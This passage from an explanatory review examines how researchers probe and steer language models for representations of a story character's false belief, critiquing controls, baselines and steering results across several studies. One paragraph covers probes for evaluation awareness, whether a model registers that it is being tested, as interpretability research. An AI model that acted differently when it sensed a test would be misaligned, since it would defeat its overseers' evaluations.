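### Changing the text around the story

If a model has worked out that Noor missed the swap, a few meaningless words before the statement should make no difference. Bortoletto and colleagues tested four changes to the text that don't alter what Noor believes at the end of the story.

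| Change | Expected effect | Accuracy for the character's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random tokens before the statement | Worse | Generally lower |
| A second statement, taken from another story | Worse | Lower in all models |
| A note that the statement refers to the end of the story | Better | Generally lower |
| A sentence in the story that gives the character's first belief | Better | Higher |

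The note about time specified the end of the story to remove an ambiguity. The statement that the pitcher contains oat milk is true at the start, when Noor fills it, and false after the swap. But accuracy generally fell with the note.

Accuracy for reality stayed high throughout, falling only slightly, to about 95%, when the second statement was added. A probe couldn't judge reality that well if the added text had hidden which statement to judge, so confusion about the statement doesn't explain the losses for the character's belief. Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that models represent reality robustly but other people's beliefs in a brittle way. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that the activations show the same sensitivity to small changes that researchers had seen in models' answers.

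When the wording changes, these models' answers change, and their representation of the character's belief seems to change too. This weakens one argument for hidden knowledge. If only the answers had changed, one could argue that the wording was hiding a stable representation of the belief.

The sentence about the character's first belief, such as "Noor believes that the pitcher contains oat milk", made the probes more accurate. In the tests by Gandhi and colleagues, the same kind of sentence made most models' answers worse. The two studies tested different models, so the comparison is loose, but a change that makes a belief easier to read from the activations does not necessarily improve the answers.

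The probes also don't show whether the intermediate layers hold the content of the belief (oat milk) or the choice between Noor's view and reality. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* points out that *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* doesn't separate the two.

### Models that watch videos

Some language models also take images or video, which they convert into vectors and process together with the text. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, tested such models with GridToM, a set of 1,296 short animations with written descriptions. Each animation shows a grid with three rooms and two figures. In the false-belief version, a closed door keeps one figure from seeing what happens outside its room. In the true-belief version, the door is open.

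Li and colleagues trained probes on the attention heads of two models with about 7 billion parameters each, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL. In LLaVA-Next-Video, probes on many heads from the middle layers to the last accurately predicted the labels for the figure's point of view, whereas in Mistral only those on a small group of heads in the middle layers did. The researchers suggest that the simple grid makes beliefs easier to carry through to the final layers.

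There are two other possible reasons. One is that the studies labelled their examples differently. Zhu and colleagues labelled a statement by whether the character would agree with it. Li and colleagues counted an example as true only if it combined the right point of view with the right conclusion about the belief, so a false example could have either one wrong. With these labels, a probe could score well partly by recognising whose view of the scene the model had been given, rather than what the character believed.

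The other is the small amount of data. They used 148 examples for the probes and kept 37 of them for validation. If each of those 37 supplied one test item, about ten of a thousand heads that carried no information would reach 70% by luck.

Given both video and text, LLaVA-Next-Video got 53.2% of the true-belief questions and 42.8% of the false-belief questions right, but it got both questions of a pair right in only 0.8% of cases. In about 94% of the pairs, it got exactly one right, as would happen if it gave the same answer whether the door was open or closed. People got nearly everything right. If the model's heads do encode the figure's belief, that information had almost no effect on its answers.

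In *Video-Only ToM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used real videos filmed from a person's own point of view instead of animations. They gave the models only the video and a question about the person's goal, belief or next action. For each attention head, they tested whether a probe could distinguish the right answer from wrong ones for the same video. In LLaVA-Next-Video, the heads where this worked were mostly in the middle layers, and the distinction became weaker in later layers.

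In this experiment, information about the right answer seems to fade before the model answers, which could help explain its wrong answers. But Liu and colleagues labelled answers only as right or wrong, with no separate labels for the person's belief and for reality. When the person's belief is true, a head's activations can indicate the right answer even if they encode only the scene.

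## What does a successful probe prove?

A probe that predicts Noor's belief on new stories shows that the model's activations contain enough information to work the belief out. The text of the story does too, so the probe's success doesn't prove that the model tracks her belief. The probe may have learned to infer the belief from facts that the model merely passes along. Or the model may infer the belief but not use it when it answers.

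### Selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of the work a probe does. They trained probes to predict the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept in all sentences, and trained the same kinds of probe on these labels. "Dog" might be a preposition throughout. ELMo can't have learned anything about such labels, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Hewitt and Liang defined

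selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random parts of speech | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes were about equally accurate on real parts of speech. But the large network also got 92.8% of the nonsense labels right, so its score on the real task is weak evidence about what ELMo had learned. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Accuracy was slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may just make words easier to tell apart.

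Bortoletto and colleagues shuffled the labels, which left no such pattern for a probe to memorise. Chance-level scores on those labels therefore don't show how much of a probe's accuracy on the real labels comes from its own learning rather than from what the model represents.

This kind of control can't show that a probe only reads out information, because a probe that added computation of its own would fail on random labels just as badly. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used an attention probe, which can gather information from many positions in a text, to predict the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's final answers to exam questions. The probe was right 88% of the time, compared with 32% for a linear probe and 28% for an attention probe trained on random labels. The paper takes the 28% as a sign that the attention probe reads out information and adds no computation. An attention probe is probably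 too small to answer exam questions by itself, but the 28% isn't evidence of that.

A control is more useful when its random labels follow something that a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying a state from a model's written reasoning into another run would succeed. Early states succeeded more often, so a probe could score well from a state's position alone. One control gave all states from the same position a single random label. Another shuffled the real labels, but only among states from the same position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so they had detected something besides position.

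Selectivity is itself hard to interpret. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb, whereas in the control task it always has the same label. Memorising is therefore the best strategy for the control task but a poor one for real grammar, so the two tasks differ in more than whether their labels mean anything. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probing method got 74% of the random word labels right. This would make it the worst method in the comparison by selectivity, although another test in the same paper suggested otherwise. Activations contain the identity of each word, which is all the control task requires, so success on it may not be due to the probe itself.

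High selectivity also doesn't establish what a probe has found. A model might link Noor's name to the last event she noticed without representing that event as something she believes, and a probe for her belief would work just as well.

### Why a linear probe for Noor's belief is interesting

A statement about the pitcher is true for Noor if she saw the swap and the statement matches reality, or if she missed the swap and the statement doesn't match reality. Let s be 1 if she saw the swap and 0 otherwise, and let r be 1 if the statement matches reality and 0 otherwise. The statement is then true for Noor exactly when s and r are equal.

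Suppose the activations hold s and r only as two separate numbers. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, a·s + c·r + d, and predicts "true for Noor" when the sum is positive. To be right every time, the probe has to meet four conditions.

| Noor | Statement | Right prediction | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the swap | Matches reality | True | a + c + d > 0 |
| Missed the swap | Doesn't match | True | d > 0 |
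| Saw the swap | Doesn't match | False | a + d < 0 |
| Missed the swap | Matches reality | False | c + d < 0 |

Adding the conditions for "true" gives a + c + 2d > 0. Adding the conditions for "false" gives a + c + 2d < 0. No weights can satisfy both, so such a probe gets at least one row wrong, which limits its accuracy to 75%.

If a linear probe exceeds the limit, the language model has probably already combined the facts, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes here. A small neural network used as a probe can combine them itself, so the higher accuracy that Zhu and colleagues got with one may come from the probe rather than from Mistral.

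Their linear result is slightly above the limit, with a 95% confidence interval of 77.4% to 79.2% for the best attention head. The best probe of the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 exceeded it by only a little more.

Their probe for both beliefs at once could be right every time even if the network never combined s and r. The four combinations of s and r are like the corners of a square, and a linear rule with four outputs can pick out every corner. For example, s + r is largest when Noor saw the swap and the statement matches reality. Only the simpler probe, which predicts whether the statement is true for Noor, supports the argument.

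The two facts can also be inferred from the wording of the story alone. In both versions the pitcher ends up with almond milk, so a statement matches reality exactly when it names the milk the coworker brought in. Noor missed the swap exactly when the story contains the words "does not see". A network that combined these two cues would label every row correctly, even if it had no notion of belief.

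### Combinations that nobody needs

*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, an online forum post by Sam Marks (2024), reported evidence that language models combine facts even when they have no use for the result. This would make a readable combination that matches Noor's belief weaker evidence that the model computes beliefs. XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of two facts is true. The rule for Noor's belief is the opposite of XOR, so a probe that can read one can read the other by reversing its weights.

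Marks took statements such as "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand", along with negated ones, and put "Alice:" before half of them and "Bob:" before the rest. He ran them through Llama-2-13B and labelled a text positive if it began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both. A language model has no obvious use for this combination, yet linear probes on its activations classified the texts almost perfectly. The same was true for other arbitrary pairs of textual features.

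He then scrambled the model's weights, which erased what it had learned. Probes could still detect whether a text contained "Alice" or "not", but on the combination they did no better than the 75% that a linear rule can reach from the separate facts. The trained network therefore does combine the facts, but it seems to do so even when the combination has no use. In such cases, finding the combination with a probe is poor evidence that the model represents a belief.

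A reader of the post suggested that a network may compute each fact slightly differently when the other is present. A small trace of this kind is enough for a probe. Suppose that the activations hold s, r and a third number t, which is 0.05 when both facts are true and 0 otherwise. The probe can then use the sum

−s − r + 40t + 0.5.

This is 0.5 when s and r are equal and −0.5 when they differ, so the probe is always right. The large weight on t makes up for how tiny t is.

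The report is informal, and attempts to reproduce its results were mixed. One reader, using a different model and product reviews, could not get above 75% accuracy but called this finding preliminary. Another found that in the smallest Pythia model, probes beat 75% only in the last layer and at one point in training. Some of Marks's own scores for the scrambled model fell below 50% because his training and test sets were small and not independent of each other. He reran the experiment with 10,000 texts to check that this problem went away.

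Bortoletto and colleagues found that belief probes kept most of their accuracy when they used only the directions in which activations vary most, which makes it less likely that the probes relied on a tiny trace. But in Marks's data, the useless combination of "Alice" and "not" began to appear at about the sixth such direction, so keeping only the first 10 or 100 would not have removed it either. This comparison is rough because his texts were much more uniform than BigToM stories.

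A better control would use a useless combination of facts in the belief stories. A researcher could add an irrelevant fact to each story, such as whether the customer is wearing a hat, and label a statement as positive if it matches reality and the customer has a hat, or if it doesn't match reality and the customer has no hat. If a probe reads Noor's belief with 80% accuracy and the hat combination with 79%, the result doesn't show that the model treats her belief differently from other combinations of facts. If accuracy on the hat combination is only 60%, the model has done something with Noor's view that it doesn't do with facts in general. Zhu and colleagues report no control of this kind, and the shuffled labels that Bortoletto and colleagues used cannot replace it.

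### What the words alone can predict

Another baseline is a classifier that uses the words of a text but none of the model's processing. If it predicts the labels as well as a probe does, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model has inferred anything.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) applied this baseline to claims that models can report on their own internal states. In one earlier experiment, researchers sorted texts into two groups by a model's activations, showed the model some labeled examples and asked it to label new texts. The model did better than chance, which looked like introspection. Singh and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer processes them, and these classifiers matched or beat the models. When they replaced the labels with ones unrelated to the meaning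 of the texts, the models did little better than always choosing the most common label.

Another experiment used prompts that contradicted what a model had learned, for example by claiming that the capital of France is Rome rather than Paris. The model had to predict which of three groups each case belonged to, based on how strongly each answer registered in its layers. On one version of the labels, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time. A classifier that received only the embeddings of the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and no information about the conflict was right 50% of the time.

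These tests are about a model's own states, but the baseline applies to any probe. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), by Jung, Kim and colleagues (a different team from the one that built PercepToM), shows how much it can change a conclusion. Four models wrote 2,000 stories, and probes used the models' activations to predict what kinds of event would come next, such as a change in a relationship. For at least the next four events, the probes beat a guess based on how common each kind of event was. But compared with predictors that had only the text so far, they were clearly better only for the next event.

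The four-row design of Noor's stories already limits a classifier that only adds up weighted word counts to 75% accuracy, as before. "Does not see" appears with both statements, and each statement appears with both versions of the story, so every word occurs equally often with "true for Noor" and "false for Noor". This protection disappears if the researcher drops the true-belief stories, because the statement that names the milk Noor poured is then always the right one. The design also doesn't stop a classifier that uses pairs of words, so a text-only baseline should be able to combine words as freely as the model can.

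### A different wording, a different direction

A linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and researchers often speak of "the" direction for truth or belief. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) tested whether the direction for evaluation awareness stays the same when the wording changes. Evaluation awareness is whether a model registers that it is being tested. Researchers usually look for it by taking the model's average activation on prompts that announce a test and subtracting its average on prompts that resemble ordinary use.

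Noël wrote six introductions of each type and combined them in all 36 ways, leaving the task identical. The cosine of two directions measures their similarity, and is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Two directions from the same pair of introductions but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. Two directions from different pairs had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

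The choice of introductions also affected comparisons between models. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between size and the awareness score was 0.94 with one pair of introductions and −0.82 with another. A researcher could have reported that larger models are more aware of tests, or less aware, by changing only the wording. The standard test items had another weakness, since a classifier that only counted words could tell the two types apart almost perfectly.

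Noël's directions were simple differences between averages, and trained belief probes may be more stable. Zhu and colleagues found moderately similar directions with BigToM and ToMi, though these were less similar than the directions from different kinds of question within BigToM. They were more alike than one would expect if each test set had produced its own direction, but not alike enough to be a single direction for belief. Noël estimates that a fair ranking of models would need about nine wordings, even on generous assumptions. Bortoletto and colleagues ranked 12 models using mainly one form of statement, so small differences in their ranking may not mean much.

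### Whose belief does a probe find?

A supervised probe is trained on labels that people supply. Labeling Noor's belief is easy because whoever writes the story decides what she saw. It is harder to label what a model itself represents as true, especially on questions that people cannot answer.

In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed a method that needs no labels, contrast-consistent search. They turned each question into two texts, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and trained a probe to give each text a probability of being true. They did not tell the probe which answers were right. It only had to be consistent, so that the two probabilities added up to 1, and confident, so that one of them was close to 0. With p⁺ for the "yes" text and p⁻ for the "no" text, the penalty for each question was

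(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)².

If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the penalty is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, compared with 0.25 if it gives 0.5 to both. Burns and colleagues reasoned that few things in a model's activations besides its knowledge would meet these requirements.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can perfectly satisfy the consistency and confidence conditions by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether they have more than ten words. A probe that gives the two possible answers 1 and 0 for long questions, and 0 and 1 for short ones, has no penalty, although it ignores whether the answers are correct. Which property a probe finds depends on what stands out in the activations.

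They then tested this on film reviews, mainly with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The probes were meant to classify each review as positive or negative, and they did well on ordinary prompts. When the researchers ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, many of the probes sorted the texts by that word instead, and their accuracy on the reviews fell to chance.

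In the next experiment, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everybody copies. Each review was followed by a statement, again chosen at random, that Alice thought it was positive or negative. The probes now predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's tone. With an instruction-tuned model, Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before the result was equally clear. A probe trained with labels still classified the reviews well, so the information about them had not disappeared.

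Farquhar and colleagues also tested an opinion that the prompt didn't state. In the worked examples, Alice sorted texts by topic and always gave the wrong answer about companies because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the probes predicted the wrong answer Alice would give. The probes differed only in the random numbers their training started from.

A character's opinion can be so prominent in the activations, which is encouraging for a study of theory of mind. But in the main experiment the text stated Alice's opinion outright, so the model didn't have to infer it from what she had seen. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the probe might be detecting something even simpler, the repetition of a word. Each text contains Alice's verdict and then a proposed answer, both either "positive" or "negative", and the answer agrees with Alice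 exactly when the two words are the same. A probe that detects repetition would therefore give the same results as one that detects Alice's opinion. Whether two words match is also a combination of features, and Marks found that models can represent such combinations for no apparent reason.

A related worry comes from work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. Suppose researchers train a readout on questions people can answer, using those answers as labels. A readout of what the model takes to be true would fit the labels, but so would a readout of what a human would believe. The two differ only where people are wrong or ignorant, which is where the readout would be most useful and where nobody has labels to check it.

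The same problem affects the probes for reality in false-belief stories. An attentive reader knows about the almond milk, so "what is in the pitcher" and "what a reader would think is in the pitcher" always have the same label. Separating them would require stories that mislead most readers, for instance by mentioning only briefly, early on, that somebody had mixed up the cartons.

Even a probe for Noor's belief has a gap of this type. Its training labels give the belief Noor should have according to the story, but the model may get this wrong. If the model has concluded that she noticed the swap, it attributes the belief "almond milk" to her, and the label "oat milk" doesn't match. A probe trained on correct labels therefore underestimates how well the activations reflect the model's own view of Noor, including its mistakes. A researcher could help address this by training a probe on standard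 stories and applying it to an altered one, such as Ullman's transparent bag, to see whether the probe's errors match those in the model's answers.

### Four criteria for a belief

According to Farquhar and colleagues, the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found in 2023 that contrast-consistent search sometimes learned properties unrelated to truth. They argued that consistency does not guarantee that a probe has found the truth. A detailed novel or one person's opinions can be as consistent as a history book.

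Herrmann and Levinstein's later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), proposes four criteria for calling something in a model's activations a belief. The criteria concern the model's own beliefs, but each has a counterpart for beliefs the model attributes to someone else.

| Criterion | The model's own belief | A belief attributed to Noor |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readout is usually right about things the model can be expected to know. | It is right about Noor both when she saw the swap and when she missed it. |
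| Coherence | Related readouts fit together. "It is oat milk" and "It is not oat milk" get probabilities that add up to 1. | The readouts for Noor fit together, though they may contradict those for reality. |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading works across subjects. | It works for other characters, plots and wordings. |
| Use | The model relies on the representation to decide what to write. | The model relies on it for what Noor will say and do, but not for what is in the pitcher. |

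Uniformity matters because a probe is most useful on questions whose answers researchers don't already know. If each new subject required a new probe, researchers would need the right answers on that subject before they could train the probe. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence that the models they examined fall short of uniformity.

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four criteria with linear probes and controls, on both the residual stream and single attention heads. In large models, the probes separated true from false statements well, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. Coherence was only moderate. Training the probes on varied data produced directions for truth that held across subjects. The results for single heads were particularly good. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models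 can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which roughly defines a belief as whatever plays a belief's part in producing behaviour.

The result for uniformity needs some care in interpretation, because training a probe on varied data favours directions that work across subjects. If a probe trained only on geography also worked on chemistry, that would be stronger evidence that the model represents truth in a single way.

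The evidence is weaker for beliefs attributed to others. Accuracy is modest, at about 80% for the best probes on BigToM, though the labels are more reliable than those for a model's own beliefs because the story determines what each character believes. The similarity between BigToM and ToMi gives some support for uniformity, but adding a few random tokens before the statement made the probes worse. To test coherence, a researcher could check whether the probabilities that Noor believes in oat milk and in almond milk add up to 1, but Zhu and colleagues scored each statement separately and report only the probes' accuracy.

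Use is the hardest criterion to meet for beliefs that a model attributes to others. If a change to the activations makes a model say both that Noor expects almond milk and that the pitcher contains oat milk, it may only have swapped the two words. The change counts as altering the belief attributed to Noor only if it changes what the model predicts about her but not what it says is in the pitcher.

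## Does changing the represented belief change the answer?

A probe may find Noor's belief in a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it. Steering tests whether that information affects the model's answers. Researchers add a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs and see whether its answers change. If a vector linked to the character's belief improves the answers, the model may have worked out the belief even without steering. But the vector may simply push the model towards one kind of answer, which would raise its score on false-belief stories whether or not it had worked out the belief.

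### Adding a direction to the attention heads

Zhu and colleagues steered the two models they had probed, Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat. They used inference-time intervention, a method that other researchers had developed to make models answer more truthfully. In Mistral, they chose the 16 attention heads (out of 1,024) with the most accurate probes. Each time the model predicted the next token of its answer, they added a vector to the output of each chosen head:

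xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Σ Qₕ (Attₕ(Pₕ xₗ) + α σₕ θₕ), summed over all heads h in the layer.

- **xₗ** is the vector in the residual stream that enters layer l. The formula leaves out the feed-forward network.
- **Pₕ** turns this vector into the shorter one that head h works with, and **Qₕ** turns the head's output back into a full-length vector.
- **Attₕ** is the head's attention step.
- **θₕ** is the direction to add, taken from the weights of the head's probe. It is zero for heads that the researchers did not choose.
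- **σₕ** is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, which shows how much they normally vary.
- **α** sets the strength.

Without the term α σₕ θₕ, the formula describes the layer's normal computation. If α is 10 and θₕ has length 1, steering moves the head's output by ten standard deviations.

Zhu and colleagues compared several directions. One came from the probe for the character's belief and represented a statement as true according to the character. Another was the reverse of the direction from the probe for reality, and represented a statement as false. A third came from the probe that predicted both labels at once. It represented a statement as true according to the character but false in reality, like "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" when Noor has missed the swap. They also tested random directions to check the effect of disturbing the same heads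 in any way.

| Model | Direction added | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Both right for the same story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | None | 33% | 95% | 31% |
| Mistral | Random | 33% | 97% | 32% |
| Mistral | True for the character | 30% | 96% | 29% |
| Mistral | False in reality | 49% | 84% | 41% |
| Mistral | True for the character, false in reality | 66% | 85% | 58% |
| DeepSeek | None | 47% | 73% | 37% |
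| DeepSeek | Random | 49% | 72% | 40% |
| DeepSeek | True for the character | 50% | 73% | 42% |
| DeepSeek | False in reality | 46% | 65% | 44% |
| DeepSeek | True for the character, false in reality | 74% | 63% | 38% |

The combined direction doubled Mistral's false-belief score, while random directions had almost no effect. The plain "true for the character" direction had no clear effect on Mistral either, although it is the one used to read the character's belief. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the signal for reality may have overpowered it. Alternatively, these heads may hold information about the belief that the model does not use in its answer.

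### Better discrimination or a new bias?

The combined direction represents statements that a character believes but that are false in reality, so it favours false-belief answers. When Noor sees the swap, her beliefs about the milk are true, so the direction matches no correct answer. It could therefore raise the false-belief score just by making the model name the original milk more often.

The share of stories with both versions right helps to tell such a bias from a real improvement. It also gives two other shares:

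exactly one right = false-belief score + true-belief score − 2 × both right

neither right = 100% − exactly one right − both right.

A model that names the original milk whatever Noor saw gets exactly one version of every story right.

| Model | Both right | Exactly one right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no steering | 31% | 66% | 3% |
| Mistral, combined direction | 58% | 35% | 7% |
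| DeepSeek, no steering | 37% | 46% | 17% |
| DeepSeek, combined direction | 38% | 61% | 1% |

Mistral became better at telling the two versions apart, but DeepSeek did not. DeepSeek's average over the two kinds of question rose from 60% to 68.5% because it now got one version right in some stories where it had got both wrong. Random directions gave DeepSeek a slightly higher score for both versions than the combined direction did.

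### What changed in Mistral's answers

Zhu and colleagues list the answers that steering changed. On 100 false-belief stories, steering corrected 33 of Mistral's answers and made no correct answer wrong. In 13 of the 33, though, Mistral's original answer already included the right belief but gave the wrong letter, as in the story of Juan's tomatoes, so steering only had to correct the letter.

The right option was (a) in 18 of the 33 stories and (b) in 15, so the vector did not simply favour one letter. But some of the corrected answers accurately describe what the character believed at the start of the story, which is not what the question asks. Mistral wrote that Cheng believes his projector is ready to use "before the power outage", and that Rohan believes his clay is soft "before the incident". These answers suggest that steering sometimes shifted the model towards the earlier part of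 the story rather than the character's present belief.

Steering lowered Mistral's score on the 100 true-belief stories from 95% to 85%, because ten answers that had been marked right were now marked wrong and none improved. In the story where Noor saw the swap, the steered model still gave the right letter but then began to comment on the question, and the scoring did not accept the answer. The same thing happened in a story about a swapped package. Zhu and colleagues blame part of the lower score on answers in the wrong format, so the drop probably exaggerates how often steering made Mistral treat a character's true belief as false.

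### Other questions and other tests

A vector for beliefs should also affect what a model predicts the character will do. Zhu and colleagues applied the combined directions from the belief questions to BigToM's action questions and to its backward questions, which ask the model to infer a belief from an action. The first number in each cell is the score without steering.

| Model and question | False belief | True belief | Both right |
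|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, action | 30% to 40% | 92% to 90% | 26% to 33% |
| Mistral, backward | 22% to 38% | 91% to 73% | 16% to 22% |
| DeepSeek, action | 48% to 57% | 77% to 75% | 31% to 37% |
| DeepSeek, backward | 50% to 57% | 64% to 57% | 29% to 28% |

Answers to the action questions improved slightly, and a new bias doesn't easily explain the improvement. On the backward questions, the average did not rise for either model, so the effect there was mostly a shift from one kind of error to the other.

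Steering with the same directions raised Mistral's score on ToMi's false-belief questions from 63.8% to 71%, but raised its score on all ToMi questions only from 66% to 67.9%. Its results on tests of general knowledge and grammar were almost unchanged. Steering therefore didn't damage the model in general, but it may also have affected how the model handles parts of a story other than beliefs.

### Steering without probes

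Bortoletto and colleagues steered their 12 Llama-2 and Pythia models with a simpler method, contrastive activation addition, which needs no probes. The model reads each story p twice, once with a positive ending c⁺ and once with a negative one c⁻, such as the right and the wrong statement of the character's belief. The steering vector for a layer is the average difference between the two activations over all N stories:

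v = (1/N) Σ [a(p, c⁺) − a(p, c⁻)].

They multiplied v by a number between 1 and 2 and added the product to the residual stream after one layer, at every position after the prompt. These are the results on belief questions for the four models with the highest scores after steering.

| Model | False belief | True belief | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 13B | 44% to 88% | 52% to 85% | 35% to 66% |
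| Llama-2 13B, instruction-tuned | 56% to 94% | 84% to 97% | 47% to 91% |
| Llama-2 70B | 87% to 97% | 90% to 99% | 78% to 95% |
| Llama-2 70B, instruction-tuned | 75% to 97% | 69% to 92% | 56% to 89% |

Most of these rows combine scores from different experiments, because Bortoletto and colleagues report a separate layer and strength for almost every score, apparently whichever worked best. The false-belief score could then come from a vector that favours the original belief, and the true-belief score from one with the opposite bias. The last column avoids this problem, because a model that gets both versions right in 91% of stories must score at least 91% on each kind of question with the same vector. For the instruction-tuned 13B model, all three scores come from one setting. It got exactly one version right in 9% of stories, down from 46%, so a change in bias can't explain its improvement.

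Picking the best setting still inflates the results. With 100 test stories, chance could put the best of 120 unrelated settings about 13 points above their average, which is too little to explain a rise from 47% to 91%. But Bortoletto and colleagues report no comparison with random vectors, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on the particular direction.

The results for the other eight models, which are smaller, are much weaker. Steering brought the share of stories they answered correctly in both versions to between 54% and 61%, which a model may reach by always choosing the same letter. In the story of Ravi, whose mangoes a monkey eats, the two versions list the options in a different order, so (a) is right in both. If the right letter stays the same in most stories, a model that always chooses (a) gets both versions right in about half of those stories and neither in the rest.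 This would explain why the untuned 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 scored 44% on all three measures before steering, and why three Pythia models scored 54% on all three when the researchers used probes to steer them.

A preference for a letter may also explain some of Zhu and colleagues' results. With the "false in reality" direction, DeepSeek got both versions right more often, but the share of stories with neither right also rose, from 17% to 33%. Mistral changed in the same way when they fitted a new combined direction to the backward questions. The share with both right rose from 16% to 41%, and the share with neither right rose from 3% to 36%. Answers in an invalid format could also have contributed. Mistral's main result doesn't have this problem, since only 7% of its stories had neither version right.

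Bortoletto and colleagues also tested stories in which an irrelevant event replaces the swap, and report that steering improved the answers on these too. But for all 12 models, these scores are identical to the true-belief scores before and after steering, so they add no independent evidence.

Vectors made from belief questions worked surprisingly well on the backward questions. The instruction-tuned 13B model went from 31% to 87% for both versions, which is higher than GPT-4 or people scored in the tests by Gandhi and colleagues. Adding one vector probably did not make a model of this size much better than people at inferring beliefs from actions. The vector may instead have helped the model pick up regularities in how GPT-4 wrote the items.

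### CoSToM

Li, Shi and Deng (2026), in *CoSToM*, use "steering" to mean a kind of training. They worked with conversations in which two people negotiate over food, water and firewood, or one tries to persuade the other. A model might correctly say that its partner wants firewood and then offer water. To fix this, they ran two copies of the same model. The first read the conversation. The second received the first copy's activations from a chosen layer and answered questions about what the speakers believed, wanted and intended. They then kept the second copy fixed and trained small sets of extra weights in the first copy's early layers until the second gave the labelled answers.

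The researchers chose early layers because the second copy answered best from those activations. But an early layer has barely processed the text, so the second copy may have received little more than the conversation and inferred the answers from it. With activations from the first layer of Llama-3-8B, the second copy identified one negotiator's wishes 37% of the time, close to the base model's 40%.

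After training, the second copy used the new activations to write the next turn in the conversation. Three graduate students rated how well the replies in 100 negotiations reflected the partner's mental state. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama-3-8B's score rose from 0.165 to 0.485. Training extra weights more widely on the same material gave only 0.31. But to get the top rating, a reply had to mention the partner's mind explicitly, as in "You believe that...". A reply without psychological phrasing could score zero, so one that simply offered the firewood might do badly.

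Li and colleagues had no matched true- and false-belief conversations, so we cannot check whether their results reflect a shift in bias. Their method also lets the model learn from more than a thousand labelled conversations, so it may have taught the model to infer mental states, whereas a fixed vector could at most have brought out what the model had already learned.

### Releasing a belief or pushing an answer

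A fixed vector cannot contain the answers to individual stories. If the same vector helps a model answer "oat milk" when Noor missed the swap and "almond milk" when she saw it, the difference must come from how the model processes the two stories. Bortoletto and colleagues also add the vector only after the prompt, so it doesn't change what the model stored while processing it. Their larger models therefore probably had the relevant information before steering. That information could be Noor's belief, or just the fact that she did not see something, which the steered model then combined with the rest of the story.

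The evidence from DeepSeek better fits a push towards one answer. So does the "think" vector in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, which raised false-belief scores and lowered true-belief scores although it captured only a difference in wording. Mistral seems to show some of this push and some improvement in distinguishing the stories. But part of its gain came from matching letters to answers it had already written, and the direction that worked favours false beliefs.

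Tests that ask about two characters would help show whether a vector acts on Noor's belief in particular. The coworker knows about the almond milk, so such a vector should change the answer about Noor but not the answer about the coworker. In experiments by Rivière and colleagues, a model seemed to represent that somebody was mistaken without firmly linking the mistake to that person. A vector that strengthened such a general signal could pass every test that asks only about Noor.

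Steering should also leave other answers unchanged. If it also makes the model answer that the pitcher really contains oat milk, the vector has changed more than Noor's belief. The answer options should be ordered so that always choosing the same letter gives no advantage, and the belief stated in an answer should be scored separately from the answer's format. None of the vectors was designed to replace "oat" with "almond" in Noor's belief. An interchange intervention, which copies activations from a run on a different story, can test that replacement more directly.

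Researchers can also remove a direction from a model that already answers correctly, which they call ablation. If θ has length 1, they replace each activation x with

x′ = x − (x · θ) θ,

so that nothing remains along θ. If the model usually relies on this direction for Noor's belief, it should start to fail the false-belief questions and still say correctly what is in the pitcher. Such a failure would be better evidence of normal use than an improvement from steering, because a strong added vector can push activations far outside their usual range and produce effects that never occur otherwise. If the model kept answering correctly, the result would be harder to interpret, since other heads might carry the same information.

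## By what internal steps does a model work out what a character believes?

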